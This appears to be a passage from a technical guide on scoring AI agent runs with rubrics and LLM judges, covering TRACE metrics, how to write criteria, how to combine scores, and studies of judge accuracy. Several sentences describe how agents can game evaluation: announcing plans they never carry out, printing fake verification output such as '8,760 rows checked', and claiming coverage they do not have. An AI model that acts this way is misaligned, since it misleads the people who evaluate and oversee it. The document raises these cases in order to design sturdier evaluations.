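**Hallucination** is the share of steps with an unsupported thought. The judge compares the thought at step t with Eₜ₋₁, the evidence the agent had before that step. Plans and reasonable inferences are acceptable, but a specific fact that is missing from the evidence or contradicts it counts as a hallucination. If one of five steps contains such a fact, the score is 0.2. In Run B, the agent collected no evidence but stated a price in its only thought, so its hallucination score is 1 and its efficiency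 is undefined.

**Adaptivity** concerns what an agent does after a tool fails. The judge gives 1 if the agent recognises the failure in its next thought and takes a sensible alternative as its next action, and 0 if it gives up or repeats the failed call. But the published prompt shows the judge only the thought, so an agent could get credit for announcing a new plan without carrying it out.

### How Kim and colleagues tested TRACE

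To test a judge, Kim and colleagues needed runs with known flaws. They started with GTA, a benchmark of tasks involving images and other files, which has one human-curated reference run per task. GPT-4o first listed the other orders in which the same tool calls would still work. It then rewrote correct runs to add problems:

- For inefficiency, it added a repeated or irrelevant call, or replaced a direct tool with a clumsier one. The final answer had to stay correct.
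- For hallucination, it made a thought misreport a tool's output. For example, the tool might read "Magna" on a beer bottle and the agent might then call it "Heineken".
- For adaptivity, it made the agent try an unavailable tool with a plausible name, such as "FastOCR", and then recover.

Kim and colleagues kept only the examples that all three checking models accepted. A person checked a random sample and agreed 98.79 percent of the time. The dataset, Meta-GTA, has 761 runs, of which 168 are correct and efficient, 171 are inefficient, 251 contain hallucinations and 171 test adaptivity. A second dataset, Meta-m&m's, has 735 runs without thoughts, so it tests only efficiency.

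Kim and colleagues compared TRACE with an ordinary LLM judge that read the whole run without an evidence bank. Each cell shows the ordinary judge's accuracy in percent, followed by TRACE's.

| Judge model | Efficiency, Meta-GTA | Hallucination, Meta-GTA | Adaptivity, Meta-GTA | Efficiency, Meta-m&m's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 86.1 → 85.8 |
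| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 | 84.4 → 86.1 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 | 88.1 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 86.5 → 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 | 44.6 → 64.1 |

The clearest benefit is for efficiency on Meta-GTA, where every judge improved by 4 to 15 percentage points. A list of tool outputs seems to help judges identify which calls contributed nothing. On Meta-m&m's, only the smallest model improved by more than 2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. For hallucination, o3-mini gained 0.01 points.

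We can learn little about the evidence bank from the adaptivity results, because the adaptivity prompt doesn't include it. The test was also easy, because Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write a successful recovery into these runs. A judge could score very well by calling nearly every response adaptive.

High accuracy on the other measures can be misleading too, because most steps in the dataset have no flaws. If the runs average four steps and each run with a hallucination has one affected step, 251 of about 3,040 steps contain a hallucination. A judge that never reported one would then be 92 percent accurate. The improvements are therefore more informative than the accuracy figures, and the share of inserted flaws that each judge found would be more informative still.

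Kim and colleagues also checked whether TRACE gives equally valid orders of tool calls the same score. They selected sound, efficient runs that differed only in that order, so an ideal judge would score each one 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the state before it, averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. TRACE also had a higher average and less variation than PIPA with each of the other four judges.

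This comparison is somewhat unfair to PIPA, which wasn't designed to measure efficiency. TRACE's stability also comes partly from its formula. Reordering the calls leaves the same evidence in the bank, so the score can change only if the judge makes a different decision about what was necessary.

More importantly, the prompt for generating alternative runs allowed only tools that the original run had used. The test therefore shows that TRACE can handle different orders, which are the easiest kind of variation to tolerate, but not that it treats a database calculation and a Python calculation equally. TRACE's design should help with that, since it compares neither with a reference.

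The flaws were also artificial. GPT-4o inserted them on request, and requiring three models to agree probably removed ambiguous cases. Real agents make mistakes that are harder to classify, such as running a search that looked promising but proved useless, so accuracy on real runs could be lower.

### What TRACE misses

TRACE detects waste only among the calls that the agent made, so it can't detect a better method that the agent never tried. If an agent makes twelve monthly queries when one would have been enough, and uses all twelve results in its answer, its efficiency is 12/12, or 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't find the shortest possible path, which would be extremely hard without a reference.

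TRACE also doesn't check whether the evidence was sufficient for the question. Run D used all of its twelve daily queries to calculate $49.10, so its efficiency is 1 as well. No tool failed, so adaptivity doesn't apply. The hallucination judge might flag a claim that twelve days represent the whole year, but it would have nothing to flag if the agent left that assumption unstated. Run D could therefore get perfect scores even though its method is unsound. To detect this, TRACE needs an additional coverage requirement, like the one in the list for the price task.

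Finally, TRACE counts correct knowledge as hallucination if it came from the model's memory. An agent that writes "2023 had 8,760 hours" without looking it up is right, but the fact isn't in the evidence bank. Kim and colleagues chose this definition to measure whether agents can select and use the right tools. The definition works well for run B, where the price had to come from the database, but it is too strict for arithmetic and common knowledge, which a competent analyst wouldn't look up either.

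"Ungrounded" would be a more accurate name for this measure than "hallucination". An evaluator can also specify for each task which facts the agent should get from a tool. In the price task, the agent needs a tool for the prices but not for the number of hours in a year.

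## Writing the criteria and combining the scores

A rubric for the price task should give a low approach score to run D, which averaged only twelve days of prices, and full marks to an agent that used an unusual but sound method. Whether it does so depends on how the evaluator words the criteria. Whether anyone notices run D's low score depends on how the evaluator combines it with the other scores.

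### From failures to criteria

Listing the failures that would matter to a user is a good way to start. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE2EVAL*, drew on people's written reasons for preferring one coding agent's output to another. Of these reasons, 58.5 percent mentioned whether the requested functions were complete, 33.8 percent mentioned whether the code ran, and 26.2 percent mentioned robustness. Experts used these concerns to define 11 dimensions. They didn't use the frequencies as weights, which is sensible because a rare fault can be serious. *TRACE2EVAL* scores finished software, not the steps that produced it, but the same procedure works for agent runs.

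The table applies it to the price task. Each failure belongs to one dimension and has a yes-or-no criterion, along with the evidence the judge should look at.

| Failure | Dimension | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | Tool usage | The agent queries the price database | Tool calls |
| Asks about another hub | Tool usage | Its price queries name the user's hub | Arguments |
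| Averages real-time prices | Tool usage | Its price queries request day-ahead prices | Arguments |
| Asks for 2022 | Tool usage | Its price queries request dates in 2023 | Arguments |
| Gives a wrong price | Correctness | The answer is one price within 5 percent of $48.20 per megawatt-hour | Final answer |
| Uses too few hours | Approach | The prices it averages cover every hour of 2023 | Arguments and outputs |
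| Averages twelve monthly averages equally | Approach | Every hour has equal weight in its average | Query or code |

The four tool-usage criteria count equally. Under approach, the coverage criterion has a weight of 3 and the equal-weighting criterion has a weight of 1, because missing most of the year is a much worse mistake than weighting unequally. A run with no price query fails every criterion for tool usage and approach.

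| Run | Tool usage | Correctness | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole year, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: no query, right answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: whole year, wrong unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: twelve days, answer within tolerance | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Naming the evidence in a criterion stops an agent from earning marks by describing work it didn't do. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how computer-using agents recover from errors, tells its judge not to count claims found only in the agent's final message. The judge must also accept other routes to the required end state, even if the criterion names a particular application.

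Evaluators disagree about whether to look at runs before writing criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write criteria from the instructions alone, so that knowing the answers couldn't bias them. But *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) warns that people who work only from instructions tend to miss details that surface once somebody attempts the task. An evaluator can get most of both benefits by drafting the rubric from the task, revising it after a few trial runs, and freezing it before scoring the runs to be compared. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents, instead has a model write criteria about mistakes in the run it is scoring. This gives the agent specific feedback, but it makes scores hard to compare because each run is scored on different criteria.

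### Making a vague criterion checkable

Words like "sufficient" leave the standard to the judge. If the first draft of the rubric says, "The agent used sufficient data," one judge might pass run D because it used 288 prices, and another might fail it because the year has 8,760 hours. In *ClawTrack*, the judge's scores matched people's slightly less well on whether the agent had verified its results than on the process scores overall. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of "sufficient verification".

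A checkable version would be:

> The agent's average uses the day-ahead prices for every hour of 2023. The agent passes if the query outputs contain all 8,760 hours, or if the database computed the average over the whole year. It fails if any part of the year is missing. The agent's statement that it covered the year does not count as evidence.

The new version states what is enough and where to look. It also allows for an agent that has the database compute the average and so would get back a single number instead of 8,760 rows.

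*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar principles for criteria that a language model writes. Each criterion should have an explicit pass condition, test one requirement, and make sense without outside references or other criteria. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, adds that experts should specify units, dates and tolerances so that the judge doesn't have to search the web.

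Criteria can be split too finely. If one criterion checked the number in the answer and another checked the unit, run C would get half marks for a price a thousand times too high. A number and its unit are useful only together, so one criterion should check both.

### Yes-or-no items and scales

A scale can capture qualities that come in degrees if each level has a description. For the coverage criterion, 0 could mean no data, 1 part of the year and 2 the whole year. The middle level tends to be harder to score. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores items from 0 to 2, the judge and people gave the same score 91.8 percent of the time. The most common disagreement was the judge giving full credit (2) for criteria that people scored as partly met (1).

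*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that supports yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories in the same rubric. The software calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect another. The judge must explain every verdict. Criteria can have negative weights, which subtract marks for a specified fault.

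The judge can also answer "cannot assess", and by default the software then leaves the criterion out of the score. If the judge gave that answer for run B's tool usage and approach because there were no queries, only correctness would remain and run B would wrongly get a perfect score. The judge should answer "cannot assess" only when part of the record is missing or unreadable. If the record is complete and shows no query, the judge should answer "no".

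Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on three kinds of text, including students' chemistry answers and reports by research agents. On 819 decisions about the chemistry answers, it agreed with human graders 78.0 percent of the time, and 80.7 percent when the prompt included five graded examples. A smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task reached 86.8 percent. On reports by three research agents, two judge models ranked the agents in the same order but agreed on only 78.5 percent of individual criteria.

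The third test used 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On the four scales, which covered qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38 to 58 percent of the time and came within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. This is weak evidence for yes-or-no criteria in general, because the test included only one, factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness, and a scale with more levels offers more ways to disagree.

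Yes-or-no items are still the better default because disagreements about them are easy to investigate. Several items with different weights can also express degrees, as the two approach criteria do for run D. A described scale makes sense when the evaluator can't list the relevant facts in advance.

None of these tests shows that a rubric measures the right things. Rao and Callison-Burch assume that the user's rubric is well designed, and they describe checking this as an open problem.

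### Testing the rubric against people

Trace2Eval's procedure for calibrating a rubric has two stages, and the order matters. In the first, Shi and colleagues made people agree with each other:

1. Two annotators independently scored the same software from 0 to 2 on each dimension and wrote down their reasons.
2. The researchers compared the scores and reasons, clarified the descriptions of each level, and had the annotators score again until they agreed well enough.
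3. A third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the software, and set the reference scores.

In the second stage, the LLM judge received the human rubric, but its scores didn't match the reference scores well. Shi and colleagues then revised the judge's instructions over several rounds, adding details such as what evidence to inspect and where one dimension ends and another begins. They kept the dimensions, weights and reference scores fixed. This is a good safeguard, because an evaluator who could also change the reference scores might improve agreement by moving them closer to the judge's.

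On 56 pieces of software, the judge agreed with the reference 93.0 percent of the time on whether a dimension deserved more than zero, compared with 92.9 percent for the annotators. But across all three levels, the judge's weighted average Cohen's kappa with the reference was only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for the annotators. The annotators had an advantage because the third annotator had seen their scores. Even so, the two annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.34.

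If nearly everything gets the same score, raters would often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. That may explain some of these figures. Even so, the calibrated judge seems much better at detecting unusable work than at separating adequate work from good work. An evaluator using this procedure should also keep some scored runs out of the revisions, to test the new instructions on runs they weren't written for.

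Shi and colleagues also had agents use feedback from the rubric to revise the software they wrote, which raised their scores by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Scores rose less in every combination when agents just received the original request again. The gains show that the criteria were specific enough to act on, but not that users would notice the improvement, because the revisions were scored with the same rubric.

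Two of Rubricon's checks need no human scores. One compares how often a stronger and a weaker model pass each criterion:

edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate.

A criterion with an edge near zero barely separates the models. Tkachenko and colleagues remove a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, since that suggests it rewards the wrong thing. This rule is risky for agents. If a stronger model more often answers from memory, as in run B, "The agent queries the price database" would have a negative edge, and the rule would remove the criterion that catches the problem. A negative edge is a good reason to reread a criterion, but not to remove it automatically.

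The other check has a model write deliberately bad answers whose flaws the rubric might miss, then adds criteria for those flaws. An evaluator can do the same with runs. Runs B and D are good test cases for the price task, because a rubric that gives either one full marks isn't measuring the method.

### Rubrics by experts, by task type and by task

Expert rubrics take a long time to write. Building *LIFESEARCH*, which has 4,014 expert-written criteria for 203 tasks, took more than 4,500 hours of human work, or about 22 hours per task. The resulting scores seem meaningful, since the benchmark's ranking of agents correlated at 0.89 with a human ranking.

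A cheaper option is to have a language model write one rubric for each type of task and reuse it. Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, does this in three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and writes a rubric, by default with five dimensions. Each has a weight and descriptions of scores from 1 (broken) to 5 (exemplary). For a task that chains several software services, the dimensions might include choosing the right service, passing the right parameters and recovering from errors.
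2. A judge scores every step of the run on every dimension and estimates how relevant the step is to that dimension.
3. A program combines the steps into a score for each dimension, giving later steps more weight, and can then filter out runs that score too low on any dimension.

Ding compared the scores with human rankings on three agent benchmarks. AdaRubric's average correlation was 0.77, against about 0.46 for a judge with fixed dimensions such as helpfulness and fluency. That judge is a weak baseline, however, since GPT-4 without any rubric averaged 0.62. AdaRubric without the filter averaged 0.72.

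On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a generic fixed rubric had a correlation of 0.51, a hand-written template for the domain had 0.65, and a generated rubric had 0.72. Ding then added relevance weighting and the filter to the generated rubric, which raised its correlation to 0.79. Half of the total gain therefore came from replacing generic dimensions with a template that a person wrote once for the whole domain.

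Two details of AdaRubric need care. The main formula for combining steps is

dimension score = Σ(score × relevance × recency weight) / Σ(recency weight).

Relevance appears only in the numerator, so irrelevant steps count as if they had scored zero. If a run has two steps with equal recency weights, one relevant with a score of 5 and one completely irrelevant, its score is 2.5. Dividing by Σ(relevance × recency weight) would give the expected 5, and Ding's own statistical justification normalizes this way. The other problem is that the judge scores one step at a time, so it could miss the flaw in run D.

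Ding also had five experts rate rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5.

| Source of rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic dimensions | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Hand-written domain template | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| AdaRubric | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The generated rubrics look nearly as good as the experts'. Their main weakness was that they missed specialised problems, such as limits on how often an agent may call a service.

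A model can also write a new rubric for each task, but studies of how well such rubrics score answers are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, using either their own generated criteria or criteria written by people. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria. The researchers had selected difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer looked more polished, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers. Tkachenko and colleagues generated rubrics that ranked answers more like expert rubrics did than rubrics from five other generators, but the average correlation was still only 0.43. They recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

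Generated criteria often lack the facts that make them checkable. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research, found that other generators named most of the experts' criteria but left out their values. On the price task, such a rubric might include the criterion "States the average price" without giving $48.20, and run C could pass. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly describes rubrics that models write without examples as generic and under-specified.

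An expert's time is therefore probably best spent correcting a model's draft, supplying the reference values and deciding which criteria are essential. The dimensions can stay the same across tasks while the criteria inside them change. This keeps the main advantage of task-specific rubrics and still lets an evaluator compare an agent's tool usage on price questions and on refunds.

### Weighted averages

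The simplest way to combine dimensions is a weighted average. If sⱼ is the score on dimension j and wⱼ is its weight,

overall score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

The sums include only the dimensions that apply. If a task needs no tools and tool usage is blank, the other weights share the total between them. With equal weights, the four runs get:

- run A: (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.00
- run B: (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33
- run C: (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67
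- run D: (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75

Run D, which got the right answer by luck, ranks above run C, whose only mistake was in a unit. That ranking suits a user who needs the price once, but not a developer choosing a procedure to reuse.

Different weights can reverse the order of runs C and D. C scores higher than D whenever the weight on approach is more than 4/3 of the weight on correctness. With weights of 0.2 for tool usage, 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for approach, C gets 0.70 and D gets 0.625. No set of weights is right for both the user and the developer, so the evaluator has to choose weights for a stated purpose, preferably before seeing the scores.

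Experts often set the weights. In Trace2Eval, accuracy counts for 50 percent of the score, code quality for 35 percent and user experience for 15 percent. Rubricon instead labels each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

Evaluators should score each dimension separately before combining the scores. If they pooled the seven criteria for the price task with equal weights, tool usage would count for four-sevenths of the total and correctness for only one-seventh. Runs C and D would each pass six of the seven criteria and get 0.86. The number of criteria in a dimension mostly reflects how many ways there are to describe its failures, which is a poor reason to give that dimension more weight.

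Averaging the scores is useful for comparing versions of the same agent, where partial progress matters. It is a poor way to decide whether a run is acceptable, because a high score on one dimension can offset a failing score on another.

### Passing every criterion

The strictest alternative is to pass a run only if it meets every criterion. If cᵢ is 1 when the run meets criterion i and 0 otherwise,

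pass = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Only run A passes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 90 everyday tasks with criteria for correctness and safety, so that a good answer can't make up for harm. Of 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed a safety criterion, such as one against disclosing a private calendar entry.

The rule also treats small and large failures alike. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files behind its decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files, and they got the same result as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. Omitting the files was a real fault, but the 28.6 percent pass rate understates how often agents chose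 the right restaurant.

When a run must meet every criterion to pass, longer rubrics are harder to pass even if no single criterion is difficult. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each of nine criteria passes only 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹). Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of the criteria that a run has met, a run that meets all nine criteria passes only 83 percent of the time.

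The choice of criteria can affect rankings too. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth to first among five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions). The top four had been within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so the practical difference was small.

All-or-nothing passing works well when every criterion is essential. An evaluator who also includes criteria that are desirable but not essential should report a second score. For example, *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal computer tasks, gives each run a weighted score and separately reports the "perfect rate", the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion.

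### Gates

A gate sets a minimum score for a dimension. If gⱼ is the gate on dimension j, a run passes only if

sⱼ ≥ gⱼ for every gated dimension.

With a gate of 0.5 on every dimension, only run A passes. Run B fails on tool usage and approach, run C on correctness, and run D on approach. Unlike all-or-nothing passing, gates allow minor faults, so a run with scores of 1, 1 and 0.75 would pass.

In Ding's example, a run scores 5 for search, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, the weighted average is 3.8, which is above a cutoff of 3.5, but a gate of 3 on reasoning rejects the run.

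Ding also presents a proof that no cutoff on the average can solve this problem, but the proof assumes that the other dimensions can score as high as needed to reach the cutoff, and real scales have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a run that falls below the gate on dimension j has an average below 1 − wⱼ(1 − gⱼ), where the weights add up to 1. With three equal weights and gates of 0.5, that limit is 0.83. A cutoff of 0.84 would therefore reject every run that fails a gate, including run D, but it would also reject a run that scored 0.8 on every dimension and passed all the gates. Ding's practical conclusion is still right, because a cutoff high enough to replace gates also rejects many acceptable runs.

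A small difference in judgement can decide whether a run passes a gate. On the five-point approach scale in EnergyEvals, a strict judge might give run D a 2 and a lenient one a 3. These scores convert to 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so run D passes the gate only with the lenient judge. People should review runs that score close to a gate.

A dimension score can also hide a serious fault. An agent that queries 2022 instead of 2023 meets three of the four tool-usage criteria and scores 0.75, which passes the gate. The solution is to make each essential criterion, such as the identity check in the refund task, its own gate.

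Gates are the best rule for deciding whether an agent is fit to use, especially when it can move money or change records, as in the customer-service tasks in *τ-bench*. They are less useful for tracking an early agent's progress, because it may improve considerably without passing any of them.

### Keeping the scores separate

An evaluator can also report the three scores separately. For run D, the profile is (1, 1, 0.25). Users with different priorities can then apply their own weights or gates.

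*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training computer-using agents, assesses what the agent accomplished separately from how it worked. The assessment of how it worked covers process quality, efficiency and side effects. It also records whether the agent or the environment caused a failure, and how uncertain the judge was. These details help in choosing training examples. A run with repeated useless actions may be a poor demonstration even if it succeeded, while a run that recovers well from an error may be worth studying.

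Profiles become misleading if the evaluator averages each dimension over many runs and discards the individual results. Suppose one agent scores (1, 1, 1) on half its runs and (0, 0, 0) on the rest, while another scores (1, 0, 1) on half and (0, 1, 0) on the rest. Both average 0.5 on every dimension, but the first agent gets all three dimensions right in half its runs and the second never does. A report should therefore include the share of runs that pass every gate as well as the average for each dimension.

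Separate scores are best for finding out what to fix. But when each agent is better on a different dimension, someone still has to decide which dimension matters most to choose between them.

### When one fault costs marks twice

A weighted average assumes that each dimension adds new information. If one mistake lowers the scores on two dimensions, the average counts it twice. *DRACO* tells its rubric writer to check for this by treating two criteria as measuring the same thing if one observable mistake would make both fail.

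The rubric for the price task fails this test. An agent that queries all of 2022 by mistake fails the tool-usage criterion about dates. It also fails the approach criterion, because its prices don't cover any hour of 2023. If the 2022 average is outside the tolerance, the run scores (0.75, 0, 0.25), for an average of 0.33. The evaluator can fix this by changing the approach criterion to "The prices it averages cover every hour of the year it queried". The 2022 run then scores (0.75, 0, 1), for an average of 0.58, and run D still fails the criterion.

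The run should still get zero for correctness. That dimension measures whether the result is right, whatever the cause, and the user still has the wrong price even if the evaluator has already penalized the query. The rule against penalizing the same mistake twice should apply only to tool usage and approach, which both describe how the agent worked.

Run B is a harder case because its missing query causes the zeros for both tool usage and approach. A strict reading of *DRACO*'s rule would therefore merge the two dimensions. A better test is whether a plausible run could fail one criterion and pass the other. Run D fails only on approach, and the run that queried 2022 now fails tool usage but passes approach, so the two dimensions measure different things. If the evaluator penalized run B only under tool usage and left approach blank, its average would rise from 0.33 to 0.50. With gates,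 the choice makes no difference, because one failed gate is enough to fail the run.

Overlap is easy to miss when the dimensions have different names. AdaRubric checks that the names of its dimensions aren't too similar, but this wouldn't detect the problem with the 2022 query. Among ShellBench's publicly released tasks, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for covering a child's school pickup. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails, so the criterion partly measures completeness. If a correctness criterion required the same plan, one omission would count as both an incomplete answer and unsafe behaviour.

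The evaluator can look for such overlaps by listing pairs of criteria that almost always fail together in the trial runs and reading the critiques. When both criteria in a pair describe the same mistake, the evaluator should reword or remove one. The evaluator should keep both if they fail together only because difficult tasks cause several mistakes at once.

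## How an LLM judge scores and criticises a run

An LLM judge receives a criterion and a run, and returns a verdict with a written critique. Suppose it has to score run D, which averaged only twelve days of prices, on the approach criterion "The prices it averages cover every hour of the year it queried". The judge gets the user's question, the criterion, and a numbered list of the agent's tool calls with their outputs. A careful judgement then takes five steps:

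1. Find the calls that supplied prices. There are twelve, each for the first day of a month.
2. Check what they returned, which is 24 prices each, or 288 in total.
3. Compare that with the criterion, which requires 8,760.
4. Look for anything that could fill the gap, such as a later query for the rest of the year. There is nothing.
5. Write the critique, then the verdict.

The critique might read:

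> Calls 1 to 12 each request one day of 2023 and return 24 prices, 288 in total. No other call requests prices. The year has 8,760 hours, so most of the prices are missing and the criterion is not met.

A developer can check this against the record in a minute, and code can confirm that the cited calls exist and returned 24 rows each. A critique such as "The approach was mostly reasonable but could have used more data" contains nothing specific to check.

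The judge should write down the evidence before the verdict. A language model produces text in order, so evidence written after a verdict can't have influenced it and may only rationalise it. Even when the evidence comes first, the critique may not describe how the judge reached its score, for the same reason that an agent's written reasoning may not explain its actions. The critique is still useful because people can compare it with the record.

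### What counts as evidence

Tool outputs count as evidence because software outside the model produced them. If the database returned 288 rows, the agent received 288 prices, whatever it says later. The agent's account comes from the model being evaluated, so a judge could score honesty, but not coverage, from the claim "I covered the whole year".

When the agent writes code, the judge has to read the code as well as its output. A Python tool prints whatever the code tells it to, so an agent can produce the output "8,760 rows checked" with a single line that checks nothing.

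The judge also needs enough of the record. *MCP-Bench* tells its judge to score only from observable evidence, but gives it a summary of the run. A summary saves money and fits into the judge's context, but it may leave out the one tool-call argument that was wrong. In conversations with a simulated user, the user may be at fault instead of the agent. Ma and colleagues have a separate judge check whether the simulated user behaved coherently, which helps to avoid blaming the agent when the user contradicted the script.

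For some criteria, even a complete record of the tool calls isn't enough for a judge to score a run. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 24 investment-banking tasks, which take a banker five hours on average and end in spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers independently checked one agent's work on each task, against 2,464 criteria in total. They agreed on 92.1 percent, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Dücker and colleagues then compared four judging systems, including their own, Gandalf, and repeated the comparison on 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and booking appointments.

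| System | What the judge examines | Errors on banking tasks | Errors on assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The record of the run | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Changes to the files and text extracted from them | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a fixed workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | The files and tools, in whatever order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% |

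Autorubric and Archipelago both did better when the run left evidence for the judge to check. Autorubric got 5.9 percent of verdicts wrong when the criterion was about a specific value, because the call that writes a value leaves it in the record, and 17.0 percent wrong on visual presentation, because no single call records what the finished slide looks like. Archipelago did well on banking, where most of the evidence was in the files, and badly on the assistant tasks, where a sent message may leave no file behind.

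Gandalf's judge opens spreadsheets, runs code and queries the environment's tools. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, so it can't alter the work it is grading. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked. Gandalf's lead is only weak evidence that giving a judge this much access helps, because the four systems differ in many ways and the people who built one of them ran the comparison. When Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's specialised data tools but left it the files, its accuracy hardly changed.

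### Critiques that justify a score and critiques that help the agent

A critique can justify a score to a developer or help the agent revise its work, and these uses need different critiques. For run C, which gave the price in the wrong unit, a good justification would be "The answer is $48.20 per kilowatt-hour. The reference is $48.20 per megawatt-hour, so the answer is a thousand times too high." If the agent received this, it could copy the reference without checking anything. A better critique for revision would be "Compare the unit in your answer with the unit in the database output", which directs the agent to the error without giving it the answer.

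Mistakes also matter more when the agent uses the critique to revise its answer. If a judge wrongly says that run A's data are incomplete when justifying a score, the agent loses some marks, which a developer can restore after reading the critique. An agent that receives the same critique may abandon a correct answer.

The evaluator should report scores before and after revision separately. If run B's agent, which guessed the price, is told that no tool output supports its answer, it may query the whole year and earn full marks. The revised score then measures what the agent can do with a reviewer. That is the right measure if the agent will have a reviewer when deployed, but it hides that the agent guessed at first. The two scores can differ a lot. When Shi and colleagues returned rubric feedback to coding agents, scores rose by about 10 percentage points.

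### How accurate judges are on single criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, another test of judges on agent criteria. Each of its 2,458 items contains an agent's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, with an average length of 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 contain runs by coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4 percent (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) and then resolved their disagreements.

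Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the more common verdict:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria the judge accepts + share of unmet criteria it rejects) / 2.

A judge that accepts everything gets 50 percent. The table shows 5 of the 18 models. The last three columns break down the results for coding runs and roughly correspond to correctness, approach and tool usage.

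| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs | Requested outcome | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The human annotators averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding runs. The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a trained person, although the human scores are probably inflated because the final labels were developed from the annotators' own. Newer models may do better. But Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, so judges will probably do worse with a carelessly written rubric.

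Judges can also be much better on one dimension than on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the second most accurate of these five on planning and the least accurate on tool use. An evaluator who checks only a judge's overall accuracy could get a reliable approach score and an unreliable tool-usage score. The small Qwen model is nearly as good as the others on reports but much worse on coding runs, so a test on short texts is weak evidence of how well a judge can read a long run.

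Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. Some judges accept partial evidence, such as prices for eleven months when the criterion requires twelve. Others add requirements, for example by failing run A because the agent never stated how many rows it had received. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict, so a judge's strictness can vary with the type of run, and measuring it once isn't enough.

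### How accurate judges are on single steps

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested whether judges can score each step of a run. The benchmark has 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, and experts gave each step one of three labels:

- +1 if the step is correct and makes progress, such as a valid query for the right data;
- 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be down;
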